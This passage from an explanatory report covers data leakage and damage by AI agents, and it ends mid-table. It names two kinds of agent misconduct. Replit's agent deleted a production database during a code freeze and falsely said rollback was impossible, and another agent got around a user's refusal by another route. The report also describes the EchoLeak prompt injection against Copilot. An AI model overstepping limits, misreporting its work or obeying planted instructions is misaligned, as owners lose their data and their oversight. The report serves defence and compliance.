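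An attacker could use this method against the Munich firm without access to its systems. A lawyer working on the merger can open Keller's file, so Copilot can open it for that lawyer. The permission check would succeed because Copilot would be acting for an authorized user, and the check would not detect that somebody else had written the instruction. Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that a model accesses or reveals data beyond what its user intended.

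#### Five months to a fix

Microsoft attempted a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim waited for Microsoft to finish before publishing on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". Part of the delay came from explaining a new kind of flaw to the right teams at Microsoft.

GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), which reproduces the official record, gives two severity scores for the flaw. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the US standards institute NIST rated it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attack would be easy, would need no account and could expose highly confidential data. Only Microsoft assumed that an attack could also affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data.

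Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers didn't have to install the final fix. But they also couldn't repair the flaw themselves during the five months before the fix, when they didn't know it existed.

#### Whether anyone used it

The available evidence indicates that EchoLeak harmed no customers. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any were affected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's disclosure also said nobody had exploited it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation in the official record on 14 June 2025, and the entry was unchanged in November 2026.

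Microsoft had an interest in concluding that no customers had been affected, but it was also better placed than anyone else to search its own logs. Gruss also said the evidence suggested that no customers had been affected, according to Windows Central. Aim's agreement carries some weight because the company sells protection against such attacks and would have benefited from a real victim. Someone may still have used the flaw unnoticed, since the attack involved hiding its source.

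Windows Central also reports that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations open to the attack, though this does not show that any of them were attacked.

The owner of the data would have had a hard time detecting the attack. The attacker's email would have been in the lawyer's mailbox, but the lawyer had no reason to open it, and its instructions were hidden. Copilot's answer might have looked normal. The best chance of detecting the attack would have been a record of what Copilot read and what left the firm as a result, which Microsoft could more easily keep than the firm could.

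Gruss expected similar flaws in other agents, including those that use MCP, because these agents handle trusted and untrusted text in "the same 'thought process'". That inference is reasonable given how language models work, but Aim demonstrated the flaw in Copilot, and each other product would need its own test.

### Replit's coding agent

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was using it to build an application and posting about the experience. Tom's Hardware reports that after about a week he had complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data" but still sounded positive about the product.

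On the ninth day Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the project's live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to make no changes. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the case to 18 July, the day Lemkin wrote about it publicly.

Programmers normally try things out in a development version of a system, separate from the production version, which has the real users and records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post on 20 July that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. In the post, which NDTV reproduces, he called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

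The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. No database setting enforced it, so the database carried out the deletion command, which came from an account with permission to delete. Microsoft's Legenzoff had warned developers about this kind of gap two years earlier and recommended read-only accounts for functions that only need to read.

#### The agent's account of what happened

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin then recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

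Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up the answer or didn't know what recovery options existed. The second explanation is plausible. The Stack quotes Replit's description of rollback as covering database changes and affecting "your entire development environment", which could leave a reader unsure whether it also restores a production database. When a description is ambiguous in this way, a model can still answer confidently that recovery isn't possible.

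Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent about the deleted database, it answered that it had "panicked". Lemkin already had reason to doubt its explanations, because he had found lies or half-truths in an apology email it had written before the deletion. The answer isn't good evidence of why the agent deleted the database, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. The commands the agent ran and the conversation before them would be better evidence.

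#### Replit's changes

Masad announced that Replit was automatically separating development and production databases, improving rollback, and building a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. Replit also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

The separation is the most important of these changes, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. An agent that can reach only a development database can still delete it, but the real records survive. Planning mode lets the user enforce a freeze, which Lemkin could only request.

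Lemkin used the agent daily and read its messages, but still learned of the deletion only afterwards. Watching the conversation wasn't enough, because the agent could run a command as soon as it wrote one. To stop the deletion, Lemkin would have needed an approval step before the command ran, or an agent without permission to run it.

### Write actions that cannot be undone

Lemkin got the data back, so the deletion turned out to be reversible. Whether someone can undo a write action depends partly on the action and partly on what the owner arranged beforehand:

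| Action | How the owner might undo it | What may still be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database | Restore a backup | Everything added since the backup |
| Overwriting a document | Return to an earlier version | Nothing, if the service saved every version |
| Sending an email | Cancel it during a short delay before it goes out | Confidentiality, once it has gone |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | Ask other companies to freeze it | Whatever they can't freeze in time |

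A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it too. If the Munich firm's assistant used an account that controlled both the client database and its backups, one mistake could delete both. The firm should also practise restoring the data, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's output to know whether the data can be recovered.

Developers can make some actions reversible by changing the tool. A `delete_client` function could mark a record as deleted and erase it 30 days later. An email tool could save a draft, or wait ten minutes before sending. These delays matter little when nobody is in a hurry, but they would annoy a lawyer who needs to send a contract before a deadline.

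The Munich firm could restore a deleted client record from a backup, but it couldn't undo a disclosure once someone had read the record.

#### Deletions in 2026

Coding agents have continued to delete data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. The article's summary wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, so its other details may also be unreliable. If the nine-second figure is right, a person watching the screen would hardly have had time to read the command, understand it and stop it, so any useful check would have had to come before the command ran.

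SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a different mistake, involving Windows folders that point to other folders. A program that empties a junction as if it were an ordinary folder can delete the files in the other location. Human approval is less useful here because the person might see only the name of a temporary folder and agree to the deletion without knowing that the folder leads to thousands of files elsewhere.

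*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security software, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The count can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without damage. But with 188 cases, Replit's deletion is hard to dismiss as a freak event.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report on the exchange's initial findings, describes an attack that began more than four months earlier:

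1. In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the systems that store and move cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the employee's credentials. The attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.
2. In September, a second engineer went through a job interview with a fictitious company and downloaded malicious code.
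3. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. On 29 October, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run the script that began the theft.

In the third step, the AI tool helped the attackers, who already controlled one engineer's computer, reach two people with access to the wallets. This help was important, but the attackers also needed the fake interview, the stolen credentials and the final script.

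An internal AI tool could have helped the attackers by using permission to run commands on colleagues' computers, finding a password in the company's files, or delivering harmful code that a colleague trusted because it came from inside the company. The Reuters report doesn't specify which. In the first case, the main fault would be the tool's broad permissions, and any remote administration program with the same permissions might have worked equally well. If the attackers had to persuade a model to do something it should have refused, the model's judgement would also have been at fault.

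The day after the theft, Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence that the wallets' private keys, the secret codes that authorise transfers, had leaked. The attackers apparently didn't need to copy the keys, because they could submit withdrawals through a Binance system that was allowed to make them. The Munich firm faces a similar risk on a much smaller scale. If its assistant can send email, someone who controls the assistant can send email too, without the password to the firm's mail service.

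The first transfers moved 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Binance suspended withdrawals after an alert about large transfers, but some routes stayed open, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The exchange promised to cover customers' losses, so most of the loss falls on its own funds.

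Binance had chances to notice the attack before the theft. The June break-in showed that someone was targeting the wallet team, and the theft came nine days after the AI tool was used. A record of what the tool did on 20 October, and on whose authority, might have exposed the attackers in those nine days. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt its systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials.

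### Faults that needed a model and faults that didn't

One way to tell whether an incident depended on AI is to ask whether the harm could still have happened if a fixed program had done the same job with the same permissions.

| Incident | Could it have happened with a fixed program? | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Asana | Yes | Nothing to the bug |
| postmark-mcp | Yes | Nothing to the copying |
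| EchoLeak | Not in this form | It treated text in an email as an instruction |
| Replit | Only if someone had programmed the deletion | It chose to delete data despite the freeze |
| Binance | Unclear | Unclear |

Asana's server could have returned the wrong data to any program that sent it a request. Companies have long stored many customers' data on shared systems, and keeping each customer's data separate is a standard design problem. The blind copy in postmark-mcp would also have leaked every message sent by a simple invoicing program. Malicious packages were a problem on npm well before language models had tools.

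AI still played a part in both incidents. Asana built the server so that assistants could reach its data, and the bug didn't affect firms that had never connected an assistant. The developer of postmark-mcp took advantage of people who wanted to give an assistant email access quickly. The Stack reports that researchers criticised users for granting "god-mode permissions" to tools they hadn't checked. Demand for new AI integrations may therefore make these ordinary faults more common, even though the model doesn't cause them.

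EchoLeak is closer to a fault of the model, though it also has a long history. The official record classes it as injection, a category that includes older attacks in which a program mistakes part of its input for a command. For example, a web form might pass a customer's name to a database in a way that lets text entered as the name delete a table. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately. A language model by itself has no equally reliable way to separate the lawyer's request from the attacker's email.

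Replit's deletion had two causes, one from each group. The agent ran a destructive command during a freeze, which a fixed program without such a command could not have done. Replit had also given an agent working in development access to a production database. A programmer with the same access could have made the same mistake, which is one reason software companies separated development from production long before AI agents existed. The agent's false statement about recovery came from the model, and no database permission would have prevented it.

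The deletion of 48,000 files is harder to classify. An agent may have chosen to delete a folder, but an ordinary cleanup script can also mishandle junctions. Even a model that understood the request correctly could delete the wrong files if its command followed a junction into another folder.

The distinction affects what an organisation should fix. A more capable model might have made Replit's deletion less likely and EchoLeak harder to exploit, but it would not have protected Asana's customers or anyone who had installed postmark-mcp. Separating the databases would have protected Lemkin's records from mistakes by any model or colleague.

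## European data protection law when a model picks the recipient

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Some of its rules assume that an organisation knows, before any data moves, which companies will receive it and in which countries. The Munich firm may not know this if the model picks the recipient while it works.

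The GDPR protects people, not companies. The query "Keller GmbH Lindner AG merger" names only two companies, so the most damaging leak in the example may fall outside the GDPR. The query could still count as personal data if a company's name identified its owner, or if the search company could link the query to a particular lawyer. The firm's duty to keep its client's secrets applies whether or not the GDPR does.

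Keller's record also holds the name and email address of its contact, Anna Vogt, which are clearly personal data. If the model searches for "Anna Vogt Keller GmbH merger" to find a press statement, the search company learns that Vogt is connected with a possible merger.

### Controllers and processors, call by call

A controller decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and follows its instructions. The roles depend on what each company does, so a company isn't a processor just because it is named as one in a contract.

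The Munich firm is a controller because it decided to use an assistant for its own legal work. The model can't be one, since only people, companies and other organisations can be controllers. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), suggests first working out what the roles would be without an AI agent. The firm would be responsible if a trainee searched for Vogt, and it is equally responsible when a model does.

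| Tool call | Who receives Vogt's details | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| `search_clients` | The AI provider, when it gets the record | Processor |
| `web_search` | The search company | Controller or processor |
| `send_email` | The mail service, if the message mentions Vogt | Processor |
| A question to a document connector such as Box's | The document service and any AI company it uses | Processor and subprocessor |

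If the AI provider used Vogt's details to train its own models, it would change from a processor to a controller for that use, because it would be pursuing its own purposes. The AEPD accepts that reusing data for training or security can be lawful, but expects the customer to check whether the provider does this.

The search company is the hardest recipient to classify. According to the AEPD, a company that receives personal data to do a job for the controller, such as storing or translating text, is a processor. If an agent instead obtains personal data from another organisation's records, both sides are controllers. A search for Vogt's name partly fits both descriptions, because the agent sends the company personal data to run the search and may obtain more from the company's records.

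Microsoft's terms for Bing grounding make Microsoft and the customer independent controllers. That classification fits a company that keeps queries to improve its own product, whereas one that deleted each query after answering it would look more like a processor.

If the search company is a processor, the firm needs a data processing contract with it. If it is a controller, the firm needs a legal basis for giving it Vogt's name, and the search company has its own duties towards Vogt, even though the two have never dealt with each other. The AEPD also describes a case in which the outside company has neither role, because it receives no personal information and can't link the request to a user. A search for "Keller GmbH news", sent from an account the whole firm shares, might be such a case.

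Owning a connector also doesn't determine whether a company is a controller or a processor. Box would normally be a processor for the firm's contracts. But in one of the AEPD's examples, a clinic's agent sends treatment costs to a patient's insurer, and the insurer is a controller because it uses the data for its own business.

### What the firm has to know before data moves

Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR apply to every tool call. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for a stated purpose and not use it for an incompatible one. Data minimisation requires it to use only the data it needs for that purpose.

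The firm holds Vogt's details to work on Keller's case, and a news search about the merger is probably compatible with that purpose. Adding Vogt's name to the search is harder to justify under data minimisation, because the search works without it.

In its guide, the AEPD illustrates data minimisation with an agent that needs to check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one employee. The AEPD says which it does depends on how the organisation designed the task and instructed the agent. It warns that an organisation could breach the minimisation principle if it doesn't control which tools an agent can call, how often the agent calls them and what the agent writes in the arguments.

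The firm would therefore struggle to blame the model for the Vogt query. Experiments have found over-sharing in every model family tested, even when no one attacked the model, so a regulator could reasonably say the firm should have expected it.

An agent can also reduce the data an organisation gives away. The AEPD notes that when an agent visits a website in place of an employee, the site may be unable to set cookies or build a profile of that employee.

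Articles 13 and 14 require the firm to tell people about the recipients of their data. Article 13 applies if Vogt gave the firm the details directly, and Article 14 if they came from someone else, such as a colleague at Keller. Both allow the firm to give "categories of recipients", so a privacy notice could mention web search companies without naming any. But the AEPD says that if an agent adds recipients, the organisation must disclose their identity to people like Vogt and to staff whose data the agent sends.

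Article 14 has an exception for data that a lawyer must keep confidential under professional secrecy rules. The firm might rely on this for some of the people in its files, but that argument would be awkward after it had sent their names to a search company.

If Vogt later asks where the data went, naming a general category of recipient may not be enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Austria's postal service, holding that people who ask are entitled to the recipients' actual names, with narrow exceptions, such as when the organisation can't identify the recipients. To answer Vogt, the firm would need a log of what the assistant sent and to whom.

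Under Article 28, the firm needs a contract with each processor, and a processor needs the firm's written authorisation before it engages another. If that authorisation is general, the processor must announce any additions or replacements so that the firm can object. These rules can accommodate a connector whose owner switches AI suppliers and gives notice, but not a processor that the model finds by itself during a task, because the firm would have had no chance to sign a contract.

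The AEPD warns that an agent could, by mistake or because of an attack, give consent or enter into an agreement on a user's behalf to get access to a service such as a news site. If the Munich assistant had a browser, it could do this by clicking "accept" to read an article about Keller.

Article 30 requires an organisation to keep a record of processing activities, which describes what it does with personal data. The record lists categories of recipients and any transfers abroad, so it doesn't need an entry for every search. The AEPD advises organisations to update the record when an agent takes over a task, and points out that the law sets only a minimum. A firm can also name each service in its record.

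Articles 44 to 49 of the GDPR restrict transfers of personal data outside the EU and a few associated countries. The firm can send data to a country whose protection the European Commission has formally approved, or use a safeguard such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Article 49 adds exceptions for specific situations, but these exceptions are a poor basis for routine searches.

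If the search company is in Singapore, for example, the firm has to arrange the safeguard before the model sends Vogt's name there. The AEPD says an organisation without suitable guarantees should consider redesigning the agent or choosing a different type.

### Regulators on AI agents in 2026

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the ICO suggests defining agentic AI as a system that combines language models with other tools and can probably plan, reason and act. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes another passage: "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility".

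The report is less helpful on how to divide that responsibility. According to the trade association techUK, the ICO thinks it may be harder to tell controllers from processors when several companies supply parts of one system. Gillham and Luo (2026) also list purpose creep, the gradual use of data for new purposes, as one of the ICO's main concerns.

Inside Privacy notes that the ICO explicitly says its report isn't guidance. The ICO also has no authority over the Munich firm's work in Germany, because the UK has left the EU and applies its own version of the GDPR.

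The AEPD's guide followed on 18 February. Pliauškaitė, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the AEPD the first European data protection authority to publish such detailed guidance on agents. The 71-page guide treats tool calls as "de facto partial outputs" of the agent. These outputs may contain personal data even though neither the user nor the controller sees them, as with the Vogt query.

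The guide also warns that untrained staff can easily build agents outside their organisation's rules. Its example is a screenshot of n8n, the platform whose public workflows rarely include human approval.

For a minimum level of safety, the AEPD borrows the "Rule of 2" from computer security. An agent shouldn't do all three of these things without supervision:

1. process material from sources the organisation doesn't control
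2. access sensitive information
3. take actions automatically.

The Munich assistant does all three, because it reads web pages, opens client records and sends email. Requiring a lawyer to approve each email would help. On a strict reading of the rule, the firm would also have to approve any search the assistant makes after reading both a client record and a web page, since a search sends data out too. The AEPD adds that an agent can follow this rule and still send more personal data than its task requires.

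The guide warns against blaming the human supervisor for faults in a system's design. If a busy lawyer approved the Vogt query without reading it properly, the firm would still have to explain why the assistant could write such a query.

PPC Land (2026) describes the guide as a framework to help organisations, not an enforcement ruling. Bavaria's data protection authority supervises the Munich firm and could disagree with the AEPD. But both authorities apply the same regulation, so the guide is more relevant to the firm than the ICO's report.

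The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, plans guidance on areas such as generative AI, data scraping and the overlap between the GDPR and the EU's AI Act under its work programme for 2026 and 2027, according to *EDPB Sets a 2026-2027 Programme Focused on Compliance and Regulatory Coordination* (2026). The guidance on generative AI might cover agents. For now, the AEPD bases part of its analysis on the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors, which were published two years before OpenAI introduced function calling.

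The GDPR and the Court of Justice's rulings bind the firm. The EDPB's guidelines are not binding, but national authorities give them considerable weight. The EDPB can also issue binding decisions in particular disputes between authorities.

### Planned changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Four days later, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the European Parliament had no position yet and faced more than 1,000 proposed amendments. Negotiations can't start until it has one. An article from 17 November, listed in the German news site Netzpolitik's collection *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described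 the changes as planned. The GDPR's current articles therefore still apply.

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note on the draft from 11 June, lists the changes then under discussion. Two could affect AI agents directly:

- An organisation wouldn't have to inform people if it had reasonable grounds to assume they already knew, and the processing was unlikely to create a high risk. Vogt presumably knows that the firm has the contact details, but would hardly expect a search company to receive them.
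- The duty to build data protection into a system's design, which now applies to controllers, would extend to processors. AI providers acting as processors would then share it.

The list includes no change to the rules on authorising processors or keeping records. The Commission also left the transfer rules unchanged. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makes a small change to Article 49, mainly for exchanges of tax data between governments.

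Accounts of the October text differ on whether it changes what counts as personal data. Rijo writes that it contains a "relative definition", under which the same data could be personal for one company but not for another. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments kept the existing definition.

The June note suggests how both descriptions could arise. It leaves the definition unchanged but adds an article on pseudonymisation (replacing identifying details with something like a code). Under this article, people could count as unidentifiable for a company that can't reverse the code, even though the organisation holding the key can identify them.

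If this became law, the Munich firm could replace Vogt's name with a code before sending Keller's record to the AI provider. The provider might then hold no personal data about Vogt, although the firm still would. This wouldn't help with the web search, which needs Vogt's real name to find newspaper articles.

### Can a firm list the recipients in advance?

Some argue that a model has less freedom than it appears to, because it can call only the tools the firm has connected. The firm can therefore list the companies behind those tools, assess them and sign contracts before anyone uses the assistant.

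The AEPD recommends such a list, in the form of a catalogue of approved services that records their versions and how far the organisation trusts each one. The organisation can also use the catalogue to block calls to services the model has made up. Each type of task can then have its own shorter list. For example, an agent that answers questions about regulations doesn't need web access if the organisation already has an up-to-date collection of them.

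The other side replies that the list can be out of date or incomplete soon after the firm approves it. The AEPD provides evidence for this view too, noting that even services from a single provider often change independently, under different terms, and that research agents can consult hundreds of websites by themselves. PromptArmor's findings on connectors that change or call other AI services also support this view.

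Which side is right depends on the tool:

| Kind of tool | Can the firm list the recipients? |
|---|---|
| The firm's own database | Yes, though the AI provider belongs on the list because it reads the results |
| A search company or mail service under contract | Yes |
| A connector from a directory | Yes at first, but the list needs updating when the owner changes suppliers or servers |
| Email to any address | Only by category |
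| A browser that can open any page | Only by category |
| Tools or servers the model finds during the task | No |

A list of categories of recipients can satisfy the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 30, so an open browser doesn't automatically breach them. The critics' case is strongest under Article 28 and the transfer rules, because the firm can't sign a contract with a category, and a safeguard has to cover the particular transfer.

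An incomplete list of recipients isn't always a problem for email. Lawyers have always written to people whose names appear in no privacy notice. Most of those people aren't processing data on the firm's behalf, so Article 28 of the GDPR doesn't require a contract with them. But a lawyer normally has a reason for choosing each address, while the assistant might choose between Anna Brandt and Anna Vogt on much weaker grounds.

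With a browser, the firm can make the missing recipient names matter less by keeping personal data out of what the browser sends. If a newspaper's website receives only an ordinary page request and can't link it to an individual user, the newspaper may have no role under the GDPR. The firm would then not need a data processing contract with it.

The list works for connectors only if someone keeps it current. The AEPD suggests that agents could help by automatically monitoring suppliers' contracts and terms. For example, an agent could detect that Box had announced a new AI supplier, but someone at the firm would still have to decide whether to object before the change took effect.

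Even a complete and current list wouldn't show whether the firm had followed Article 5, because the assistant could still send Vogt's name to an approved search company when the search needed only Keller's.

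## Methods for limiting what a tool call can send

Besides approving recipients in advance, the Munich firm can control the calls themselves. The simplest method is to remove a tool, which takes a minute. The most demanding is to label every piece of data the assistant reads and block any call that would send it to the wrong place. These methods affect who receives data, what a call contains and who can stop it. They have little effect on where a recipient handles the data and under whose terms, which depends mainly on contracts.

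### Fewer tools, narrower permissions

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs, but agents often get much more. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain that a model can use only the tools and data it has been told about, so developers tend to give it access to everything.

OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting imports only the tools a developer names from an MCP server. The Munich firm could import a document service's search tool but not its file-sharing tool. The setting would also exclude any tool the service added later, but it wouldn't block changes to the search tool itself.

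Permissions at the connected service are a second barrier, but they can be too coarse. OpenAI's older Google Drive connector can fetch files with a read-only permission. The company's Gmail connector offers tools that only search and read, but nearly all of them require the `gmail.modify` permission, so a firm that wanted its assistant only to read email would have to grant broader access.

Administrators can also restrict a tool's arguments. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes Parameter Constraints, which let ChatGPT Enterprise customers set rules for what a tool accepts. In one example, a rule limits the `to` field of `send_email` to approved domains. If the Munich firm allowed only `firm.example`, the assistant could write to Anna Brandt but not to Anna Vogt at Keller, regardless of what it had read. The model can read the rule in advance, so ChatGPT can explain the limit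 to the lawyer before trying a forbidden call.

This controls who can receive an email, but it also prevents lawyers from using the assistant to write to clients. It doesn't restrict the body of the message. Search queries are even harder to restrict. A rule could require a company name followed by "news", but it would accept "Lindner AG news" and "Keller GmbH news" alike.

The surest method is to have code write the argument. The lawyer could pick Keller from a menu, and the application could search for "Keller GmbH news" without involving the model. The assistant would then be as predictable as the simple news alert, but like the alert, it couldn't handle a request that nobody had planned for.

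### Asking a person first

OpenAI's API requests approval by default before it shares data with an MCP server, but OpenAI tells developers they can turn this off once they trust the server. The search company in the Keller example may be trustworthy, but the query is still a problem because the company has no need to know about the merger.

In ChatGPT, administrators can require confirmation before all reads and writes, before writes only, or only before important or sensitive actions. They can also allow broader use without routine confirmation. A web search is a read, so only the strictest setting guarantees that the lawyer sees the query before ChatGPT sends it.

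People may approve a dangerous tool call even when they see it first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Anthropic later measured this in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

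Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment. On the other hand, a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a search query that includes one name it shouldn't.

In real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people may review a whole plan more critically than a single step.

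#### What the request shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better approval screen helps. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

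The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
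| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the Keller query, the last version might read, "The name Lindner AG comes from Keller's record. This search would send it to the search company." It is uncertain whether that version works better than the log, because the results are also consistent with no difference. It is clearer that showing more information helps, although about a quarter of the unsafe requests got through even with the best screen.

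These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because half of what they saw was unsafe and they stopped after 12 decisions. Office work is more like Anthropic's experiment, with one bad request among many routine ones. Careful review also takes time. At 33 seconds per call, a lawyer would spend more than five minutes reviewing a task with ten calls.

Many users don't review an agent's actions at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then continued by another route.

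#### Automated approval

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making the check the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A small law firm on a Team plan may therefore have fewer chances to see a tool call before it runs, unless the firm changes the setting.

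The check includes rules about confidential information and where it may go, but Anthropic's figures come from coding. A query about Keller looks like ordinary research, so the check would have to identify the merger as secret to block it. Wu and colleagues trained a model on the decisions of 205 participants to predict which data people would let an agent share. The model was right 85.1% of the time, but the participants often gave too much or too little permission.

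A review cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that current systems often make users choose between repeated approval requests and automated decisions they can't inspect. The Munich firm could require human approval only for the few calls that matter most, such as emails to outsiders and searches made after the assistant has read a client record.

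### Splitting the task in two

OpenAI advises using separate requests for web search and private records, partly to defend against prompt injection. In its example, a web page contains instructions for the model to look up a customer and put the customer's email address into a link. Opening the link discloses the email address, even if the customer database is read-only.

The Munich assistant could work like this:

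1. The application asks the model for news about Keller, with web search as the only tool.
2. It passes the headlines to a second request that has `search_clients` but no web access. The model compares them with Keller's record and writes a summary.
3. The firm's own code emails the summary to the colleague the lawyer selected.

The third step matters because the second request contains both a private record and text from the web. A planted instruction in a headline could still distort the summary, but the model has no email tool at that point, so it can't email the record to an attacker.

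The split keeps Lindner's name out of the search, but not secrets that were in the first request from the start:

| What the first request contains | What the search company could learn |
|---|---|
| The lawyer's own words, "Is the Keller merger in the news?" | A merger involving Keller may be under way |
| "Find this week's news about Keller GmbH" | Someone is interested in Keller |
| "Find this week's business news" | Nothing about Keller |

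Code should therefore build the first request from the client's name and leave out the lawyer's sentence. With the broadest search, the firm would use its own computers to pick out the articles about Keller, but it might miss a report in a small local paper.

Splitting the task controls what the query contains, and anyone who can read the code can check that it does. But it suits only tasks whose steps follow a known order. Suppose a headline mentions an unnamed bidder, and the lawyer wants the assistant to check the record and then search again. By then the model knows Lindner's name, so the second search could reveal it. An application that allows further searches would have to start each one from public text alone.

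### Checking each value before it leaves

*ArguShield* is a program that runs between the model and the tool. It holds each proposed call, splits the arguments into individual values and gathers evidence about where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether the tool should receive it. For example, an assistant booking a hotel may have the user's home address in a stored profile, but that alone doesn't justify sending it to the hotel.

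Fixed rules then decide what happens to the value. ArguShield keeps it in the call if all three kinds of evidence support sending it. It asks the user if the value might help but lacks clear authorisation, and it hides everything else. The researchers tested this with four models on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare:

| Protection | Values wrongly sent without asking, standard tasks | Same, high-risk tasks | Tasks completed, standard | Tasks completed, high-risk |
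|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 97% | 97% |
| A privacy instruction | 4% | 4% | 75% | 69% |
| ArguShield | 9% | 6% | 97% | 97% |

The privacy instruction prevented slightly more disclosure but made the models fail many more tasks. ArguShield's 97% completion rate depends on users approving every request for a value the task needs. If they refused every request, it would still complete about 93% of tasks. The program asked for a user's decision on roughly one value in five, but no real users took part, so the test doesn't show how carefully people would answer.

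ArguShield also cut wrongful disclosure from 84.2% to 3.1% on tool definitions from 26 real MCP servers. On 123 web tasks from another benchmark, it cut the rate from 74.6% to 12.8%, while task completion fell from 96.7% to 93.5%.

The Keller query would be difficult for ArguShield, which makes one decision per value, because "Keller GmbH Lindner AG merger" is a single value. ArguShield could hold back the query or ask the lawyer about it, but none of its three possible decisions would delete just two words. ToolMinimize, however, rewrites text inside a field.

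Most of the remaining leaks involve details the researchers considered minor, such as preferences and scheduling. On standard tasks, ArguShield wrongly released 55% of these details, compared with 2% of medical, financial and similarly serious ones. But a scheduling detail can also be sensitive, such as Keller's signing date, which could move a share price.

### Information flow control

Information flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data moves. When the model proposes a tool call, ordinary code, not the model, compares the labels with the tool's rules and determines whether the call is allowed.

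One label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and another records how sensitive it is:

| Data | Origin | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's request | Trusted | Private |
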